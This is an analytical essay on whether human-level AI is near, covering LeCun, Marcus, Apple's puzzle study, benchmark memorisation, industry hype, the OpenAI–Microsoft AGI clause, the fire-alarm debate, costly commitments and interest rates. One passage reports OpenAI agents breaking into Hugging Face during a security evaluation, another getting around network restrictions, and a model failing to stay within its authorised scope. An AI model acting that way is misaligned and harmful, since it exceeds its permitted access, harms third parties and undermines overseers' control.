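(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never is.

The formula is correct, but it sets no fixed limit on the length of a correct answer, because the error rate e can fall. Halving a small e doubles the length of answer a model gets right half the time. METR's 50% time horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which on LeCun's assumptions means errors became about 180 times rarer per minute of work. Models can also notice and correct some of their mistakes. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives it a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task, while a constant rate of fatal errors would give about 10%. METR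 had few tasks that long, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence against LeCun's claim about planning, because Astra kept written plans and, with the adapter, usually needed fewer actions than people. LeCun's case is stronger for physical work. As of January 2026, Brooks was still waiting for a robot that could deliver a parcel.

LeCun still holds that language models alone won't reach human level, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world. But his claim has become harder to test. Companies now also train language models with reinforcement learning and let them run programs, so if one of these systems reaches human level, he can say that it isn't a language model alone. Dreyfus's use of "digital computer" made his claim hard to test in the same way.

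### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Marcus, who also rejects claims that AGI is already here, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and are unreliable on others. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, it still ended its answers with 0, a mistake that a person who understood copying would not make.

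In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that more data and computing power would not make deep learning systems trustworthy. He recommended hybrids that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and models' abilities have grown quickly since, but their reliability has improved much less. Astra still failed most office workflows in AutomationBench, and OpenAI's agents became hardly more dependable on short research tasks during 2026.

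He was therefore wrong if by "the wall" he meant a limit on what the models could do, but he has been largely right so far if he meant a limit on how far anyone could trust them.

It is hard to test whether models fail on problems unlike their training data, because outsiders rarely know what the data contain. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder, so memory explains only part of the drop.

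In its audit, OpenAI also found flaws that make a model look worse than it is. It examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Unpublished games and unsolved problems are better tests, because a model cannot have memorized the answers. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score therefore counts against Marcus's objection, and so will the Navier–Stokes proof if mathematicians confirm it.

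Marcus still makes the objection, but since 2025 he has argued that models which do well by writing and running code support his view, because running code is a way of manipulating symbols. This is partly fair, since OpenAI relied on formal proof software to check the Navier–Stokes result. But he had recommended hybrids as an alternative to what the companies were doing. If they can make a hybrid by giving a language model a programming tool, the weakness he identified won't delay human-level AI by much.

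### Apple's puzzles

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tried to get around the problem of leaked answers by using four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), compared standard models with versions that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek's V3 with its R1. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The team made the puzzles harder by adding discs, checkers, blocks or passengers.

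On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The team concluded that the models had reached a fundamental limit. Landgrebe and Smith still cited the experiment in October 2026 as a sign that machines can't handle unfamiliar material.

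A rebuttal appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thanked the chatbot Claude Opus for most of the writing of *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). It makes three main objections:

- The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Apple wanted every move written out, and the longest lists exceeded what the models could produce. Asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, models did well.
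- Some of the puzzles about crossing a river had no solution, and Apple counted the models' answers to them as failures.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, while a river puzzle with few moves may require a real search.

Including unsolvable puzzles was clearly a mistake, so those results are not evidence against the models. The limit on output length explains less, because the models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at about ten discs, and the 1,023 moves needed to solve a ten-disc puzzle would have fitted within that limit.

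Small slips are a more likely cause. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves in 36% of its attempts. At 99% per move, it will almost never finish. Slips would also explain why the method didn't help, since the models would be making mistakes in carrying it out. They don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. Lawsen suggests that the models had some awareness of their own limits and cut their answers short. He later said that he had written the comment partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but the unsolvable puzzles are still a flaw in the test.

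The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long mechanical procedures without tools. Few people could write out a thousand moves without a mistake either. Marcus replied at the time that computers are supposed to be better than people at such tasks, and that ordinary software solves the Tower of Hanoi easily. But a model that can write and run that software will complete the task, which is all the employment test requires.

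### Learning on the job

People learn from much less data than models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 100,000 times as much text. Defenders of the models answer that evolution gave the child a head start, and that she also learns by seeing and touching. The difference matters little in programming, where examples are plentiful, but a lot in work that depends on knowledge found only inside one firm.

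Patel argued in 2025 that a manager can coach a new employee for months, but a model starts each session where it started the last one. Such experience matters a lot, as METR found when outside contractors took many times longer than its own programmers to fix problems in its software. A model that can't retain what it learns stays as unfamiliar with its work as those contractors were.

By 2026 the best models could learn quickly within a session. Astra picked up the rules of new games in ARC-AGI-3 from very little experience when the software around it preserved its reasoning, but did much worse when it could carry forward only its own notes. What it retains therefore depends heavily on that software. The games are also short, while an employee builds up knowledge over years.

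Chollet and Patel have both moved their forecasts earlier. This is consistent with their objections, because a critic can think that current models lack an essential kind of learning and still expect companies to add it within a few years.

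## Commercial interest, reputation and costly commitments

Many people reject claims that human-level AI is close without looking at trends or methods, because the people who make these claims most loudly sell AI. They treat such a claim from a chief executive as advertising that doesn't need to be refuted.

### How a near date can pay

In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argues that the prospect of AGI justifies the industry's enormous spending on data centres and power plants. One of his examples is a partnership between OpenAI and Nvidia worth up to $100 billion. Altman defended it on television by saying that without such construction, people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education.

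Predicting that AGI is near also helps companies hire. An unnamed executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from trading firms such as Jane Street, and if it had almost arrived, there would be little point in joining. This theory implies that companies will keep pushing the date back, so it doesn't explain why Brockman and Huang said in September 2026 that AGI was here.

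Some critics extend the charge to warnings about AI. According to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026), predictions of catastrophe inspire awe that attracts funding, and a slowdown might give companies time to raise their profits before selling shares to the public. Talk about what a future AI might decide to do also draws attention away from what its makers are doing now. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven she worries that lobbyists talk to lawmakers about AI one day killing everyone and neglect problems such as inequality. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

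The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) trace the goal of building AGI to a set of overlapping movements they call the "TESCREAL bundle", which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of this effort come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that AGI's builders use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks that can have proper safety protocols.

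This is mainly an argument about whether anyone should try to build AGI. It could be entirely right even if AGI arrived tomorrow, because an ambition's history doesn't determine whether it will succeed. That history is also more varied than a single bundle suggests. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. McCarthy was also pursuing human-level AI before several of the movements existed.

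Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he says the comparison isn't exact and he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's technical results. He sees in both a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a hidden truth that only insiders grasp, and a hope of salvation. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, for example, believers moved their predicted dates later and went on believing. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University, told him about a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. Whenever one of them died, the others decided that person must have done something wrong.

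But a forecaster who sees a disappointing result should move the date later. The Arizona group went wrong because no number of deaths could change its members' minds. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, as people do when they respond to evidence. Heaven's comparison fits those who never say what would make them doubt. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in about five years, told Heaven that the article of faith is instead the belief that it won't come.

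### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI had an unusually direct financial interest in the word "AGI". Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019 in exchange for rights to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI.

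OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), this may have given it leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. The $100 billion profit standard comes from a 2023 agreement, which reportedly required AGI to be able to earn the maximum total profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors.

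The two companies revised the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) listed these among the changes:

- An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

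OpenAI could therefore still save money by reaching AGI, but it could no longer decide by itself whether it had done so. The 2032 term suggests that Microsoft's negotiators thought AGI could plausibly arrive before then, since they bargained for rights to whatever came after it.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would make its payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the same interpretation and puts the payments at 20% of revenue. If Willison is right, Brockman's statement about AGI five months later could not have saved OpenAI any of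 these payments, although it may still have impressed customers and investors.

### What a motive does to a claim

A motive to make a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would predict AGI within ten years if it were coming, and a 60% chance if it weren't. The prediction then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises an initial estimate of 2.6% to just under 4%. If the executive would make the prediction in either case, listeners should keep their initial estimate. They should lower it only if executives are more likely to predict AGI when it isn't coming, for example because their companies are in trouble and need money.

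The hype charge is therefore a good reason to ignore what executives say and look at evidence that doesn't depend on their word, such as ARC Prize's tests or the surveys. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) complains, fairly, that journalists assume the technology's makers must know best and hardly ask where their claims come from. The article also holds that the real dispute is about framing rather than probabilities, but a claim about when machines will match people can't be settled without probabilities.

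Under some versions of the charge, nothing an executive says could count as evidence against it, because promises of AGI are advertising, warnings about it are also advertising, and requests for a slowdown are attempts to buy time before a share sale. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a member of Congress responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Few advertisers would want that response, though Wang may have expected no such law to pass.

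Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting neural networks. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to describe its products as ordinary tools. These interests don't show that LeCun or Marcus is wrong, just as Altman's wealth doesn't show that he is.

Many people also held the view when they had little to gain from it. Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that machines would probably take control at some stage, and he had nothing to sell. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person "on the lunatic fringe". The expert surveys include many academics who would gain nothing from predicting an early date.

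Not all believers outside the companies are disinterested, however, because a campaigner's salary can depend on the belief as much as an executive's does. The Contrarian points out that MIRI and similar organisations have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley.

### The fear of looking foolish

Reputation can push people in the opposite direction from money. Legg remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. A researcher who privately thought AGI might be near had good reason to keep quiet.

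*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains this silence with a psychology experiment published in 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. If each student had behaved like a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

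Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, sees calm faces, and concludes that there is no emergency. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but that it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because no test result or product will make it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once. He expects people who wait for a clear signal to still be waiting when AGI arrives. He also argues that feeling an invention is decades away is poor evidence that it is, because even inventors have felt this shortly before they succeeded. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903.

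One reader of the essay illustrated the point with a 20-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls, and should still expect 20 more just before the roll that succeeds. AGI would likewise arrive without warning if it depended on a sudden insight, but measurements such as METR's should give some warning if it depends on steady work.

Yudkowsky's essay is about preparing for AI's dangers, and it doesn't show that AGI is near. The Wright brothers are a hand-picked example, and many inventions that seemed fifty years away were. But the essay does weaken the common inference that if AGI were close, more experts would be saying so.

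Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people too calm about risks but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. She also cites a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store. All ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where customers had been unwilling to leave, some apparently because they wanted to finish their meals.

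In her view, people usually escape danger more slowly and less tidily. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She therefore thinks people can decide when to act as the evidence grows, and don't have to either act before they are convinced or wait until it is too late.

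A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that alarms are rare, and that people coordinate badly because most dangers have none. This is a reasonable defence of his worry, but events have looked more like Grace's account. For example, after METR's report on Anthropic, some well-known forecasters changed their minds in public while others did not.

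The direction of the pressure also depends on a person's peers. Goertzel told Heaven that working on AGI is now almost what a grandmother would recommend to get a job. In San Francisco today, a person may well feel foolish for expecting AGI as late as 2060.

### When belief costs something

Money and embarrassment distort what people say, so some observers look instead at what people give up. A sacrifice is good evidence of belief if someone without the belief would be unlikely to make it. It is still evidence only of what that person sincerely thinks, which may be wrong.

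Bets, such as the one between Marcus and Brundage, are the simplest case, but the stakes are usually small. Someone who bets that AI will destroy the world also couldn't collect after winning. In a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that this would happen, therefore paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. That amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. The bet is more about catastrophe than human-level AI, since machines could match people without ending the world.

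Employees can give up much more. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He said he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Both men thought the companies might soon go well beyond human-level AI.

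Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* objects that nearly everyone in the industry who predicts doom keeps working in it. It also asks whether Coxon gave up the money he had made. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he seems to have lost something. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly supported Coxon, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. He could believe this and stay because he thinks someone less careful would replace him, but he could also stay for the salary, so his staying is weak evidence of what he believes.

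People give up less by signing a statement than by resigning. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three went on building more capable models.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it paused work in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around its network restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

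These decisions count against the theory that OpenAI only exaggerates to sell more, since a shelved model earns nothing. But they concern present risks, which don't require human-level AI. A system can be dangerous because it is good at breaking into computers and bad at following instructions, while still being far below human level at most jobs. OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to stop, whatever it believed about AGI.

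Large purchases are ambiguous for another reason. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Its managers must expect high demand for AI, but that demand could come from popular chatbots and programming tools even if those tools don't match people across the range of jobs.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is also compatible with opposite beliefs about superintelligence. Owners who were certain that their company would soon have it might prefer to keep every share, or they might sell some to buy the chips they need to get there first. Owners who privately doubted it would also be glad to sell. Buyers need only expect profits, whether or not they expect superintelligence.

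Anthropic stated in the filing for its listing that it had crossed its threshold for faster AI progress, and this statement is better evidence than the sale. American law makes companies liable for materially false statements to investors, so a false claim in the filing would carry more legal risk than one in an interview. The statement also bears directly on human-level AI, because many forecasts that it will arrive soon depend on AI speeding up its own development.

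### What interest rates imply

Caplan and Yudkowsky's loan illustrates the general idea that someone who expects the world to end should be willing to borrow at a high rate. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument first published in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish apply this idea to whole economies. If investors expected AI to cause either very fast growth or human extinction, they would save less, because they would expect to be either much richer soon or dead. Borrowers would then have to offer lenders more, and real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise.

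The standard formula, with a term added for extinction, is:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The factor θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% a year and nobody expects extinction. The real rate is then 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30% after five years, the rate from then on would be 31%, and a ten-year bond would pay the average of the two, 17%.

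When the outcome is uncertain, the calculation has to average the bond's possible values, not the interest rates. A promise of $1 in ten years is worth about 74 cents today if growth stays normal, and 18 cents if AI speeds up growth and makes everyone rich. With a 20% chance of the faster growth, it is worth 63 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 4.6% a year.

| What investors expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real rate |
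|---|---|
| Growth of 2% throughout | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise normal growth | 4.1% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 4.6% |
| Certainty that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 17% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that across countries, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. When they first published the argument, they concluded that markets did not expect AI of this kind within thirty years. Yields on American 30-year inflation-linked bonds rose from roughly 1.5% above inflation in early 2023 to about 2.5% during 2025. Government borrowing and central bank policy can also move rates by a percentage point, so these figures don't show that expectations about AI caused the rise.

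Rates this low are strong evidence that investors as a group were not confident of imminent explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about small probabilities. If every investor had adopted Hubinger's lower limit of 10%, the ten-year rate would have been only about one percentage point higher.

Investors may be wrong. The usual defence of market prices is that anyone who knows better can profit by correcting them, in this case by betting that interest rates will rise. But such a bet pays only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings, and someone who expects extinction may never get that chance. A trader who is right about AI but several years early can also run out of money before the bet pays off.

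Fast growth might also lead workers to save more while they still earn wages, if they expect machines to take their jobs. And if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, everyone else's consumption may hardly grow. Both effects would hold interest rates down. Companies borrowing to build data centres would push them up, whether or not AGI was coming.

The formula also has terms for growth and extinction but not for human-level AI. An economic skeptic, who expects slow adoption, could therefore consistently predict AGI in 2030 and normal interest rates throughout the 2030s.
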